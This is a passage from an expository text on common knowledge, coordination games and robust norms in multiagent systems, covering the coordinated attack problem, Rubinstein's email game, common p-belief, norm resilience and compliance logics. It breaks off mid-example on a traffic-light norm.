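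General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows it, so B sends a confirmation, which also arrives. A now knows that B knows the plan, but B does not know that his confirmation arrived, so he cannot tell whether A will attack. Each message that arrives adds one level to what the generals know about each other's knowledge, but the sender of the latest message still does not know whether it arrived.

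Halpern and Moses prove by induction that no number of messages is enough. Suppose some plan guarantees a joint attack after *k* + 1 messages have arrived. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Under the plan neither general ever attacks alone, so the other general must attack even if the message is lost. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and *k* messages would have been enough. The same argument reduces *k* to *k* − 1, and so on down to zero. But with no messages B never hears of the attack, so no such plan exists.

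They then prove more generally that if any message may fail to arrive, messages cannot create common knowledge of anything that would not have been common knowledge without them. To prove this, they again remove the messages one by one, starting with the last. When a fact is common knowledge in a group, every member knows that it is, including the sender of the last message. The sender has the same information whether or not that message arrived, so the fact would still be common knowledge if the message had been lost. Repeating this step shows that the fact would be common knowledge even if no message had arrived.

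Halpern and Moses also show that whenever generals attack under a plan that guarantees they attack together, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. Together, the two results imply that generals with such a plan never attack. Dropping the requirement that they attack at the same moment doesn't help, because no plan can guarantee even that if one general attacks, the other will eventually attack.

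All these results concern guarantees. Suppose that each messenger independently has a one-in-ten chance of capture, and that A sends ten messengers and then attacks whether or not any get through. B attacks if at least one reaches him. A attacks alone only if the enemy captures all ten, which has a one-in-ten-billion chance of happening. Halpern and Moses accept that a plan can succeed with high probability. The coordinated attack problem therefore shows that common knowledge is necessary for the few agents who tolerate no risk.

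### The email game

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a version of the problem in which the players do accept risks. *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman 2017) works through a variant with simple numbers. Alice and Bob each choose between a safe action, A, and a risky one, B. A fair coin toss determines whether conditions are good or bad, and B yields a gain only if conditions are good and both players choose it.

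| A player's choice | Payoff if the other plays A | Payoff if the other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A, in any conditions | 0 | 0 |
| B, in good conditions | −2 | 1 |
| B, in bad conditions | −2 | −2 |

Only Alice learns the result of the toss. If conditions are good, her computer sends a message to Bob's. Each computer automatically replies to every message it receives, but each message has a one-in-ten chance of getting lost. When a message is lost, the exchange stops, and each player sees how many messages their own computer has sent.

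In good conditions, B is worth choosing only if the other player chooses it with a probability *q* above two thirds, so that *q* − 2(1 − *q*) is positive. Rubinstein then builds up the argument one message at a time.

1. If Alice's computer has sent nothing, conditions are bad, so she plays A.
2. If Bob's computer has sent nothing, either conditions are bad or Alice's message got lost. The probabilities are 10/11 and 1/11. Even if Alice were certain to play B in good conditions, B would give Bob an average of −19/11, so he plays A.
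3. If Alice's computer has sent one message, either that message got lost or Bob's answer did. The first has a probability of 0.1, and the second of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the odds are 10 to 9. If her message got lost, Bob's computer has sent nothing, and by step 2 he plays A. The probability that he plays B is therefore at most 9/19, which is below two thirds, and she plays A.
4. If Bob's computer has sent one message, the odds are again 10 to 9 that it got lost. In that case Alice's computer has sent only one message, and by step 3 she plays A. So Bob plays A.

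The same reasoning applies however many messages the computers send. After ten messages, the average in good conditions, both players know that conditions are good, know that the other knows it, and so on for several levels, but they still play A. If it were common knowledge that conditions were good, both could reasonably play B. The example therefore seems to support Lewis, since no finite level of knowledge is enough to make the players switch to B. Rubinstein found the result highly counterintuitive.

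### How confident an agent must be

Certainty is more than most agents need, and a stag hunt shows how much less will do. In this game, two hunters can catch a stag together, but each may be tempted to leave and catch a hare alone. In Binmore's version, each gets 5 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 4. Suppose a norm tells both to cooperate, and Alice thinks that Bob will comply with probability *q*. Complying gives her 5*q* on average, and breaking the norm gives her 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 2*q*. Complying is better if

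5*q* > 2 + 2*q*, that is, if *q* > 2/3.

The threshold is the same as in the email game because, in both games, a player who takes the cooperative action gains 1 if the other player does too and loses 2 otherwise.

Dov Monderer and Dov Samet (1989) adapted common knowledge to cases like this one. A fact is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least *p*, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that everyone does, and so on. Lederman notes that the standard technical definition replaces this chain with a single event, and that the two definitions can differ when *p* is below 1. Whenever this event occurs, everyone must believe with probability at least *p* that it has occurred and that the fact holds.

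The single event shows why common *p*-belief can support a norm. Suppose Alice and Bob each comply whenever they think it at least *p* likely that the event has occurred. If it has occurred, both think it at least *p* likely, so both comply. So when Alice thinks the event at least *p* likely, she must think it at least *p* likely that Bob will comply. If *p* is above two thirds, complying is her best choice, and the same holds for Bob.

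In the email game, the good conditions never become common p-belief for any *p* above 9/19. Suppose the event is "the computers have sent at least six messages". When they have sent exactly six, the player whose computer sent the fifth cannot tell whether it arrived, and thinks it was probably lost, which would make the total only five. The same problem arises with any other minimum. Both players may be very confident that the conditions are good, but when the total exactly equals the minimum, one of them is less than half confident that it has been reached.

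Without the confirmations, Alice's computer sends only one message in good conditions, and Bob's sends none. If Bob plays B when the message arrives, Alice expects him to play B with probability 0.9. B then gives her 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 on average, so she plays it. Bob knows this when he reads the message, so it is in his interest to play B too. When the message arrives, the good conditions are common 0.9-belief. Alice does not know that Bob knows about them, yet in good conditions the two now coordinate on B nine times out of ten. In the original game they never do, however many messages they exchange.

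### Optional confirmations and imperfect players

Binmore and Larry Samuelson (2001) reached a similar conclusion by letting the players choose whether to confirm a message. Binmore reports that this reverses Rubinstein's result. For any positive number of messages fixed in advance, there is a Nash equilibrium in which both players take the risky action once that many messages have gone through. In the simplest useful equilibrium, one player proposes and the other replies "OK", as friends do when they arrange to meet in a coffee shop. In other equilibria, the players first exchange many confirmations, which Binmore compares to dinner guests taking all evening to leave.

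This reply shows that Rubinstein's result depends on a seemingly harmless detail of the game, but the players must still expect the same number of messages to be enough. If Alice waits for a reply to her reply while Bob thinks that one "OK" has settled the matter, he will act alone. The number of messages is itself a convention, so the players must close a selection gap before the game begins. Friends have closed it through long experience of making arrangements.

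Lederman keeps the automatic confirmations but questions whether the players have common certainty that both are rational. The induction needs this certainty because each step assumes that the other player has carried out the step before it. For coordinated attack, he proves that if belief in the generals' rationality stops at any finite level, rational generals can attack without common belief that they will. He imagines two generals who have never met. Each thinks that the other might be a fanatic who attacks regardless, or might suspect him of being one. After some messages about their motives, both may attack for good reasons.

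In his version of the email game, Bob thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice is the kind of player who chooses B after sending a single message, although her own beliefs do not justify it. Otherwise she waits until she has sent two. If Bob has sent one message, it got lost with probability 10/19, and Alice then plays B only if she is the first kind of player. With probability 9/19 it arrived, and she plays B in either case. The probability that she plays B is therefore

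0.6 × 10/19 + 9/19 = 15/19 ≈ 0.79.

This is above two thirds, so Bob does better by playing B. Other players who think they may be facing someone like Bob can then play B too.

The unjustified player behaves like an agent who follows her instruction unconditionally. Her presence, or even the suspicion of it, gives more careful agents a reason to comply. A designer could therefore make some agents comply unconditionally and tell the others. But Lederman's reply does not help agents who do have common knowledge of their rationality. If a designer gives all agents the same calculating program and tells them so, the induction applies to them in full, and the designer has to change the messages or the payoffs instead. Lederman accepts this but claims that people do not have such knowledge of each other. He remains neutral on whether rationality is the right assumption to give up, since the proof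 also relies on other assumptions.

### Messages that arrive at uncertain times

Common knowledge can fail even if every message arrives. Suppose a message from Alice to Bob takes either one or two seconds, and Bob does not know when she sent it. In fact it takes two. After two seconds, Alice knows that Bob has the message. But he may have only just received it, and for all he knows it took one second, in which case she would not yet know that he has it. So she cannot yet be sure that he knows that she knows. That takes another second, as does every further level, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so they never reach it.

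Halpern and Moses show that the difficulty is general. When a fact becomes common knowledge, everyone must learn that it is common knowledge at exactly the same moment, and no real system is that precise. Taken literally, this means a handshake does not make a deal common knowledge, since the two people may feel it a few milliseconds apart.

Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, respond by redefining common knowledge so that each person's knowledge is tied to an event rather than a moment. When Alice sends the message, she knows that when Bob receives it, he will know that she knew the fact in question when she sent it, and so on. The two events can be hours apart, as when a pigeon carries a note between cities, provided that neither happens without the other.

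In the example, two generals have an emissary who always arrives, after one to two hours. At noon one general learns that conditions are good for an attack at sundown, and each army needs at least an hour to prepare. The generals' clocks are poor, so the good conditions do not become common knowledge in the old sense before sundown. But the first general can safely start preparing when she sends the emissary, and the second when the emissary arrives. In the new sense, they have common knowledge of the conditions at those two events. In a large family of such games, if failure is infinitely bad, a joint attack is possible in equilibrium exactly when the generals have this kind of common knowledge at some pair of events. If failure is only finitely bad, a version of this condition with common p-belief applies instead.

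The new definition solves the problem of timing, but Gonczarowski and Moses acknowledge that their form of common knowledge still does not arise in the email game, where messages can be lost. Friedenberg and Halpern propose a related notion in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (2023). Each agent, when she acts, must believe that the others, when they act, believe the same, and so on. They argue that joint behaviour does not require ordinary common belief, but that this version is necessary and sufficient for a property they think joint behaviour should have. Both proposals replace Lewis's original requirement with one that agents who act at different times can satisfy.

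### Conventions without common knowledge

Binmore's main objection is that hardly any conventions would exist in large societies if they had to be common knowledge. He relies on a theorem that a fact becomes common knowledge only if a public event implies it. An event is public if it cannot happen without everybody knowing that it has. Two people who look each other in the eye may achieve common knowledge, but he guesses that large numbers of people never do. Yet millions of people share a language, value gold and drive on the same side of the road. Some animals have conventions without any knowledge in this sense. For example, young birds of certain species learn songs from older ones, and the songs help determine who mates with whom.

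Lederman (2017) argues in *Uncommon Knowledge* that even two people in plain view of each other lack common knowledge. In his example, two game show contestants, Roman and Columba, can both see a toy boat with a mast 300 cm tall. If the mast is taller than 100 cm and both press a button, each wins $1,000. A contestant who presses alone pays $100. People judge heights slightly differently, so if the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, then for all he knows it looks 299 cm tall to Columba. If it did, then for all she knew it would look 298 cm tall to him. After 200 such steps the chain reaches 100 cm, so they lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than that.

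The contestants should still press. With these prizes, pressing is the better choice if the other contestant's chance of pressing is above one in eleven. Lederman's argument depends on adding up tiny doubts over hundreds of levels of belief about each other's beliefs, and neither contestant needs to think about more than the first few levels to be confident enough to press.

Binmore thinks that appealing to common p-belief would leave Lewis with essentially the same difficulty. He is right about large groups if the chain has to include everyone. Suppose that each of 10,000 people hears an announcement with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The chance that all of them hear it is less than one in 20,000, so nobody can be confident that everybody knows. But a driver only needs the next driver she meets to keep to the correct side, and she can be 99.9 per cent sure that this driver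 has heard the rule. The ten agents with two tasks, however, must all do their part. If each of the other nine knows the norm with probability 0.99, any one agent can be only about 91 per cent sure that they all do. With 100 agents the figure falls to 37 per cent.

One could still defend Lewis by saying that he was not trying to explain how conventions arise. The philosopher Giacomo Sillari separates describing conventions from justifying them. Birdsong and the slow spread of a language show that a convention can persist among agents who could not say why they follow it, but not what would make following it reasonable for an agent who stopped to ask.

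The distinction is useful, but it only partly supports the claim that a norm must be common knowledge. A driver who has seen thousands of cars keep left has an excellent reason to keep left herself, and that reason doesn't depend on what other drivers know. Common knowledge becomes more important when a norm has no history. Agents then can't predict each other from past behaviour, so each has to work out what the others will do from what they have heard and how they will interpret it. The students who hear about Maine are in this position.

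### Norms that a designer announces or builds in

A designer can often make a norm common knowledge, or make common knowledge unnecessary, even though a designed norm usually lacks the history that a convention has. Halpern and Moses describe two ways a group can come to have common knowledge, which they take from the psychologists Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall. People can be present together when something happens, such as a public announcement. They can also belong to a community whose members all know certain things, as licensed drivers know what a red light means. The counterpart for machines is information that a designer puts into each of them before it joins the system.

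If agents carry out their instructions whatever they expect others to do, the designer only has to install the right instruction in each one. If they adapt to what they expect of others, each agent also needs to know that the others have the norm and will follow it. The designer can build in this knowledge too. Halpern and Moses define an agent as knowing whatever is true in every situation consistent with its observations. So if every agent has the norm in every situation the system allows, the norm is common knowledge before anyone sends a message.

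The impossibility results do not apply to a norm that is common knowledge from the start, because they concern facts that agents try to make common knowledge later. The generals in the two generals problem fail only because they set out without a plan. If they had accurate clocks and a standing order to attack at dawn on Monday, they would not need a messenger.

Under this definition, agents know everything that follows from their information, even if they never work it out. An agent that has to predict the others must be able to use the fact that they all have the norm, so the designer should state that fact in the agent's program as well as make it true. The method also requires control over who joins. In the building with a hundred robots, each robot had a different programmer. If one programmer might have left the norm out, it is no longer common knowledge that every robot has it, and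 the other robots must rely on this being likely enough.

For announced norms, common knowledge of the announcement may not be enough. In the stag hunt, suppose Alice publicly promises to follow a new norm of cooperation. Binmore points out that she wants Bob to cooperate whatever she plans to do. His cooperation raises her payoff from 0 to 5 if she cooperates and from 2 to 4 if she does not. She would make the same promise in either case, so Bob learns nothing about her plans from it. A driver, however, has no reason to say "I will keep left" unless she means it, because she gains nothing by misleading the other driver. An announcement therefore works best for norms that solve a pure coordination problem. In a stag hunt, agents also need some reason to think that the others will trust the norm.

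Changing a norm is harder than installing one, because some agents may act on the new rule before others have heard of it. Halpern and Moses's remedy is timestamped common knowledge, which agents reach when their own clocks show a given time. Suppose that every message arrives within an hour and that no two clocks differ by more than five minutes. An announcement sent at 9:00 can then set the new norm to start at 10:05. When an agent's clock shows 10:05, she has received the message, and she knows that the others will have received it by 10:05 on their clocks. Timestamped common knowledge is possible in many systems where ordinary common knowledge is not.

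Sweden changed its driving side in a similar way, at a fixed time in the early hours of 3 September 1967. Even with a fixed time, if the agents' clocks differ by up to five minutes, some agents may follow the old norm for that long while others follow the new one. The designer can prevent this by telling every agent to stop at 10:05 on her own clock and start again at 10:10, so that the last agent has stopped following the old norm by the time the first starts following the new one.

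## When only some agents comply

The definition of an effective norm removes every forbidden action, as if no agent could break the norm, but in a large system some agents will. They may not have been told about the norm, they may gain by ignoring it, or they may have been built to do harm, like a computer virus. In *Robust Normative Systems*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008) therefore ask which agents must comply for a norm to work, and how many can ignore it. They apply the norm only to a coalition C, so its members lose the forbidden actions while every other agent keeps all the actions physically available to it.

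### Sufficient and necessary coalitions

Let β|D be the norm β applied only to the members of coalition D. A coalition C is sufficient if the objective φ holds whenever its members comply, whether or not anyone else does:

S†(β|D), q₀ ⊨ φ for every coalition D that contains C.

C is necessary if φ holds only when every member of C complies, meaning that every D for which S†(β|D), q₀ ⊨ φ contains C. The norm's resilience is the largest number *k*, smaller than the number of agents, such that φ still holds no matter which *k* or fewer agents ignore the norm. If φ does not hold even when everyone complies, the norm's resilience is undefined.

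In Ågotnes and colleagues' example, four agents share a computer room with one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Agent a needs the printer and a PC, b needs the printer and a scanner, c needs a scanner and a PC, and d needs only a scanner. They act in turn and take one item at a time. Under the background rules, which everyone follows, agents take only items they need, never hold two of the same kind, and take an item they need if one is free. We also have to assume that no agent puts back an incomplete set, since an agent who kept doing so might never finish.

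The norm requires an agent who has everything she needs to give it all back on her next turn. The objective is that, whatever happens, each agent will always get her full set again later.

If a ignores the norm, she can keep the printer forever, and b never gets it. Likewise, b can keep it from a. Compliance by both is therefore necessary, but it is not sufficient. Suppose a takes a PC, b takes the printer, and c and d each take a scanner. If c and d never return the scanners, b never gets one. If c also complies, d can hoard only one scanner and the other keeps circulating, so compliance by {a, b, c} is sufficient. The same holds for {a, b, d}.

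The norm's resilience is 0 because agent a can defeat the objective alone. Resilience depends on the most damaging agents, so it is 0 even though no harm would result if only c or only d ignored the norm.

If agent a leaves the room, agent b has the printer to herself and only the scanners are scarce. One hoarder still leaves a scanner for the other two agents, but two hoarders leave none, so the resilience rises to 1. Buying a second printer instead would have the same effect. In another variant, all four agents need only a PC. Two hoarders then leave one PC for the other two to share, and three leave none.

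| Situation | Sufficient coalitions | Necessary agents | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | a and b, with c or d or both | a and b | 0 |
| Agent a has left | any two of b, c and d, or all three | none | 1 |
| All four stay, with a second printer | any that include at least two of b, c and d | none | 1 |
| All four need only a PC | any with at least two agents | none | 2 |

If every agent needs one item of the same kind and there are too few for everyone, the norm's resilience is one less than the number of items. A designer can therefore sometimes make a norm more resilient by adding items, without changing the norm.

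### Whose compliance matters most

In the original example, a's compliance seems to matter more than c's. *Power in Normative Systems* (2009) measures such differences with power indices from voting theory. One of these, the Banzhaf index, measures how often an agent's compliance turns failure into success. For each agent, there are eight possible sets of other compliers. Agent a's compliance turns failure into success in three of them: {b, c}, {b, d} and {b, c, d}. Agent c's does so only when a and b comply and d does not. The index is therefore 3/8 for a and b, and 1/8 for c and d.

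This calculation treats all eight sets as equally likely, as if each agent complied independently with probability 0.5. If that probability is 0.9 instead, a makes the difference about 89 per cent of the time and c only about 8 per cent. The more reliable the agents are, the more a designer should focus on a and b.

Some patterns of compliance can't be described by a number or a list of indispensable agents. An engineer might say that a system will not overheat as long as at least one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works. Ågotnes and colleagues write such claims as logical conditions on the set of compliers. For the computer room, the condition is "a and b comply, and so does c or d". These conditions can describe any pattern, but they may be very long.

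### Resilience with 100 agents

With 100 agents, both tasks succeed only if exactly 20 agents take task 2. A norm that assigns 80 agents to task 1 and 20 to task 2 has resilience 0, because if one agent deviates, 19 or 21 agents take task 2 and one of the tasks fails. Task 1 alone succeeds if 10 to 20 agents take task 2. If the norm assigns 85 agents to task 1 and 15 to task 2, any five can deviate without making task 1 fail, but six deviations might make it fail. Task 2 alone needs 20 to 60 agents, so a norm that assigns 40 to it has resilience 20.

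Resilience competes with freedom. Suppose a norm for task 1 leaves *f* agents free and must tolerate *k* deviators. The free agents widen the range of possible head counts by *f*, and the deviators widen it by *k* at each end. The range must fit between 10 and 20, so

*f* + 2*k* ≤ 10.

The norm therefore leaves two fewer agents free for each deviator it tolerates. The least restrictive norm for task 1 leaves ten agents free and has resilience 0, while the norm that tolerates five deviators leaves none free. Ågotnes and colleagues expected this kind of trade-off between robust laws and the minimal laws that Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prefer.

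Resilience measures the worst case, so it can be a poor guide when violations are random. If each agent independently takes the wrong task with probability 0.05, the norm that assigns 85 agents to task 1 makes that task succeed about 83 per cent of the time. Mistakes move more agents out of the larger group than into it, so the average number on task 2 rises from 15 to 18.5, close to the limit. A norm that assigns 89 agents to task 1 and 11 to task 2 allows for this shift and succeeds about 99 per cent of the time, although its resilience is only 1. The norm with 89 is therefore better when mistakes are honest, though the norm with 85 is better against sabotage. When both tasks must succeed, the exact norm works only about 7 per cent of the time under such mistakes.

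### Why more compliance can hurt

A norm may stop achieving its objective when more agents comply, depending on what the objective is. Each additional complier gives up some actions, which can remove possible courses of events but never adds one. If the objective must hold on every course of events, it still holds on those that remain. But if the objective is that something remain possible, an additional complier may remove the last course of events on which it happens.

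Ågotnes and colleagues illustrate this with the objective that b might never get her full set. They don't discuss why a designer would want that. If only b complies, the objective holds, because a can keep the printer. If a and c comply as well, it fails, so {b} is not a sufficient coalition.

The two tasks give a more natural case. Suppose a norm forbids all ten agents from taking task 2, and the designer wants task 1 to still be able to succeed. If nine agents comply, the tenth can take task 2, which leaves nine on task 1, and the task succeeds. If all ten comply, task 1 has one agent too many and fails.

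For objectives that must hold on every course of events, a norm that works under full compliance has resilience 0 exactly when some agent is necessary. If no agent is necessary, then for each agent the norm works with some set of compliers that excludes her. Adding all the other agents to that set cannot make the norm fail, so the norm tolerates any single violator.

### Checking a coalition and designing for it

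How hard it is to check whether a coalition is sufficient also depends on the objective. If the objective must hold on every course of events, the worst case is that only the coalition complies, so a program needs to check only that case, which it can do in polynomial time. For other objectives, the program may have to consider every set of additional compliers, and with 20 other agents there are more than a million such sets.

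Ågotnes and colleagues prove that the general problem is co-NP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for problems where "no" answers, rather than "yes" answers, have proofs that are easy to check. Here, a single set of compliers for which the norm fails is such a proof.

The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is true under every assignment of truth values to its variables. The system has one agent for each variable, and a norm forbids the agent for *x* to enter a state where *x* is true. The system can reach such a state exactly when she ignores the norm, so *x* counts as true if she ignores it and false if she complies. Each set of compliers therefore corresponds to one assignment of truth values. The objective is the original formula, with "*x* is true" replaced by "the system can reach a state where *x* is true". The empty coalition is sufficient exactly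 when the formula is true under every assignment, and deciding that is co-NP-complete. Deciding whether a coalition is necessary, or whether any *k* compliers are enough, is equally hard.

A designer may instead know in advance which agents are reliable and look for a norm that works if they comply. This is harder still, because the norm must work whichever of the other agents also comply. The problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP and co-NP. Even if she had a machine that checked any proposed norm instantly, finding one that works would still be hard. For objectives that must hold on every course of events, checking a norm is fast, so the difficulty drops back to that of NP.

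Suppose that only the westbound train is reliable and the designer wants to prevent a crash. The priority norm does not work, because the eastbound train may enter the tunnel just as the westbound one does. The norm in the cost comparison that restricts only the westbound train works, so the westbound train is a sufficient coalition by itself under that norm. Ågotnes and colleagues do not require designers to restrict only the reliable agents, because others may comply too and the results may then be better.

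### What compliers can achieve against violators

If a coalition is sufficient, the objective holds whichever actions its members choose from those the norm allows. An insufficient coalition may still be able to secure the objective by choosing well among those actions.

If only the eastbound train follows the priority norm, a crash is still possible, because the norm lets that train stay in the tunnel, where the westbound train may run into it. The eastbound train can prevent a crash by always leaving the tunnel at once. If only the westbound train complies, it can also prevent a crash, but it must hold back when both trains are waiting and leave the tunnel at once when the other train is at the entrance.

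*Social Laws and Anti-Social Behaviour* introduces a logic for such claims. Its ability operator has one label for the coalition and one for everyone else. Each label specifies whether those agents must use "social" strategies, which follow the norm, or may use any "physical" strategy. Pedersen and colleagues express the same distinctions with a separate compliance operator. Their formula ⟨C⟩φ means that φ holds if the members of C comply and nobody else has to.

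For example, suppose both trains are waiting. Whether the westbound train (W) can ensure a safe entry at the next step under the priority norm depends on whether the eastbound train (E) must comply.

| Who must comply | Formula begins with | Can W secure a safe entry? |
|---|---|---|
| both trains | ⟨E, W⟩⟨⟨W⟩⟩ | yes |
| only the eastbound train | ⟨E⟩⟨⟨W⟩⟩ | yes |
| only the westbound train | ⟨W⟩⟨⟨W⟩⟩ | no |
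| neither | ⟨∅⟩⟨⟨W⟩⟩ | no |

A coalition has the most power when it may break the norm and everyone else must follow it, because restricting the coalition's own actions never increases what it can secure, and restricting other agents' actions never reduces it.

The compliance operator replaces the list of compliers rather than adding to it, so ⟨B⟩⟨C⟩φ means the same as ⟨C⟩φ. The formula for both groups complying is ⟨B ∪ C⟩φ. Replacing the list is useful for describing changes over time. For example, one can write that if everyone complies for one step, the objective will hold afterwards even if only C continues to comply. Pedersen and colleagues use the operator to describe their coalition of 60 per cent, which can bring about both tasks by responding to the others if 20 per cent of the agents obey their orders.

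*Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2009) develops a similar logic, which lets a program verify claims about robustness. The paper leaves out sanctions, monitoring and changes to the norm so that its results apply whatever form these take.

In the alternating bit protocol, whether a message arrives can depend on several agents' compliance. Van der Hoek and colleagues treat the unreliable channel as an agent that complies if it keeps letting some messages through. A complying channel can ensure that a new bit arrives by delivering it at once. But if it loses the first copy and the sender breaks the norm by switching to another bit, the receiver may never get the original. If the sender and the channel both comply, the bit arrives whatever the receiver does.

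Compliance also affects what the agents can infer. If the agents may do anything, the sender initially knows nothing about the receiver's state. But by assuming that everyone keeps the norm, it can work out which label the receiver last received and which it last acknowledged. Van der Hoek and colleagues call such a conclusion a "social belief". Unlike knowledge, it can be false, because someone may have broken the norm.

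### Back-up duties and the severity of violations

A designer can also add duties that apply only after an agent violates another duty. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations. Gasparini, Norman and colleagues give an example in *Severity-Sensitive Robustness Analysis in Normative Systems*, where a drone, a helicopter and a patrol boat guard a restricted area at sea. The drone must monitor the area, and if it does not, the helicopter must. If an unauthorised boat enters, one of the three must intercept it, and if none does, one must report it to headquarters.

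A back-up duty can let the group complete both tasks despite a few violators. Suppose the norm assigns 15 of the 100 agents to task 2 and 75 to task 1, and keeps ten in reserve. The reserves wait until everyone else has chosen, then fill task 2 up to 20, and any left over join task 1. If five of the other 90 agents disobey, task 2 still has between 10 and 20 agents before the reserves join, so the reserves can complete both tasks. In general, the group needs two reserves for each violator it wants to tolerate. The reserves must also comply, since one who ignored the duty and chose last could still leave task 2 with the wrong number of agents.

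Gasparini and colleagues argue that the number of violators can matter less than which duties they break. If the main aim is that no boat enters unnoticed, revealing the drone's location is tolerable, but skipping both the interception and the report is not. Adding up penalties is not a sensible way to measure severity. If a robbery typically earns six months in prison and a murder 25 years, 50 robberies would count as being as bad as one murder.

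They therefore ask the designer only which violations are worse than others, and allow some to be incomparable. State A ranks above state B if some duty is met in A but broken in B, and any duties broken only in A are less severe. A program can then check whether the guards always intercept or report a boat as long as nobody commits a violation above a given severity.

### Who the violators are

The theory of sufficient coalitions assumes that a fixed set of agents always complies with the norm, while any other agent may break it at any time. Real agents, however, may comply on some days and not on others.

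Knobbout and Dastani (2012), in *Reasoning under Compliance Assumptions in Normative Multiagent Systems*, relax this assumption by defining seven types of compliance. "Selective" obedience, for instance, requires only that at least one member of a group obeys at each step, and it may be a different member each time. They also include types of systematic disobedience. In their example, two trains stand at opposite ends of a tunnel, and a norm forbids the second train to wait. If the second train obeys, the first can avoid a crash by waiting. If the second is certain to disobey, the first can go at once. The first train has trouble only if it cannot predict what the second will do, so an unpredictable violator may do more harm than a consistent one.

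*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) classifies violations by the reasons behind them. It uses "disobedience" only for intentional violations and distinguishes four types.

| Kind of violation | Example | Does the violator want others to see it? | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | an agent does not know about the norm | indifferent | milder penalty, clearer information |
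| Direct disobedience | a driverless taxi speeds to save time | no | penalty, better monitoring |
| Justified exception | the taxi speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency | indifferent | no penalty |
| Civil disobedience | users post banned images of breastfeeding to protest against the ban | yes | penalty, review of the norm |
| Trolling | a car always speeds to show that its owner can afford the fines | yes | penalty, no say in the review |

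Slavkovik and colleagues propose a scheme in which an institution establishes whether an agent broke a norm, classifies the violation, and then responds. Violations that fit no other type count as direct disobedience, so an agent cannot escape a penalty just by claiming an emergency. The researchers have not tested the scheme in a working system, and they assume the institution makes no mistakes.

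Justified exceptions raise a problem for the theory of robust norms, which counts every violation as a failure to comply. In one of Slavkovik and colleagues' examples, a robot guide dog must obey its owner. The crossing light is green and the owner tells the dog to go forward, but it refuses because a car is running the red light. The refusal breaks the norm but serves its purpose. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that a designer can foresee every such case only in small, controlled environments, and they warn against replacing norms with constraints that nobody can break. However, an agent that may make exceptions is harder for others to predict. The benefit is clear for the guide dog, but in the tunnel, a train that made its own exceptions could act in a way the other train had not predicted.

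Different agents may break the norm by accident at different times. Over a long enough time, every agent may slip at least once, even if only a few slip on any one day. If the 100 agents repeat task 1 daily with 85 assigned to it, five violators a day do no harm, even if they are different agents each time. In the computer room, an agent who sometimes forgets to return the printer only delays the others, whereas one who never returns it defeats the objective. In the tunnel, a single slip can cause a permanent crash. For accidents, counting forbidden steps can therefore make more sense than counting violators. Ågotnes and colleagues describe a logic by French and colleagues that does this by expressing what still holds if at most one step breaks the norm.

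Ignorance tends to affect agents in groups. If one programmer in the robot building was never told about the norm, all of that programmer's robots may break it together. A calculation that treats their violations as independent would underestimate the risk that the norm fails. Resilience still gives a safe limit if the group is small enough. Ignorance is also the easiest cause of violations to remove, because the designer can tell the agents about the norm.

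When agents are self-interested, who complies depends on the norm itself. The printer is the scarcest item in the computer room, which gives a and b a reason to hoard it and also makes their compliance necessary. A designer therefore cannot assume that the violators will be c or d, whom the others could do without. One agent's violation may also lead others to break the norm. To predict who will comply, the designer has to work out what each agent would gain by breaking the norm, given what that agent expects the others to do.

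## Why an agent would comply

An agent who bases her choice on what she expects the others to do has a reason to comply if complying gives her at least as high a payoff as breaking the norm. If this is true for every agent when she expects the rest to comply, full compliance is a Nash equilibrium and the norm can sustain itself.

### When expecting compliance is enough

In the drivers' problem, a driver who thinks the other will keep left with probability *q* gets *q* on average by keeping left and 1 − *q* by keeping right. She will therefore follow a norm to keep left if it makes her more than half confident that the other driver will follow it too. In the stag hunt, an agent has to be more than two thirds confident, because she loses more by complying alone.

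When agents prefer different ways to coordinate, a norm settles who gives way. Suppose that after a dropped call, each person gets 2 for waiting while the other calls, 1 for calling while the other waits, and 0 if both do the same. A norm requires whoever made the original call to call back. She would rather wait, but if she expects the other person to wait, calling gives her 1 and waiting gives her 0. Still, she may try to change the norm by becoming known as someone who never calls back. If the other person believes this, he does best by calling.

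If each agent gets 1 when both tasks succeed and 0 otherwise, the ten agents can also sustain the norm that sends agents 3 and 7 to task 2. The norm's resilience of 0 is a weakness when agents make mistakes, but it also gives each agent a reason to do her part.

A more resilient norm may give agents less reason to comply. Suppose 100 agents want only task 1 to succeed, which requires 80 of them, and the norm assigns 85 to it. Up to five can then deviate without harm. If working on task 2 is more pleasant by 0.1, any of the 85 gains 0.1 by switching while the others comply. Agents have a reason to keep switching until only 80 remain on task 1, which leaves no margin for accidents.

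In the prisoner's dilemma, expecting the other prisoner to comply gives a prisoner no reason to comply herself, because she gains 1 by confessing no matter how sure she is that the other will stay silent.

### A traffic light

*Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2017) uses the following payoffs for each of two cars that meet at a junction.

| Driver's action | Other car goes | Other car stops |
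|---|---|---|
| Go | 0 | 1 |
| Stop | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The game has two equilibria in which one car goes and the other stops, and the drivers have no way to choose between them. They could randomise. If each goes with probability 0.3, going and stopping both give an average payoff of 0.7, so neither driver gains by changing her behaviour. But they crash 9 per cent of the time, both stop 49 per cent of the time, and on average each does no better than if she always stopped.

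A traffic light can do better. Suppose it shows green to one road at a time and red to the other, and each road has green half the time. The colours become part of the state, so the norm's table has two rows.

| State | North–south driver | East–west driver |
|---|---|---|
| North–south has green | go | stop |
| East–west has green | stop | go |

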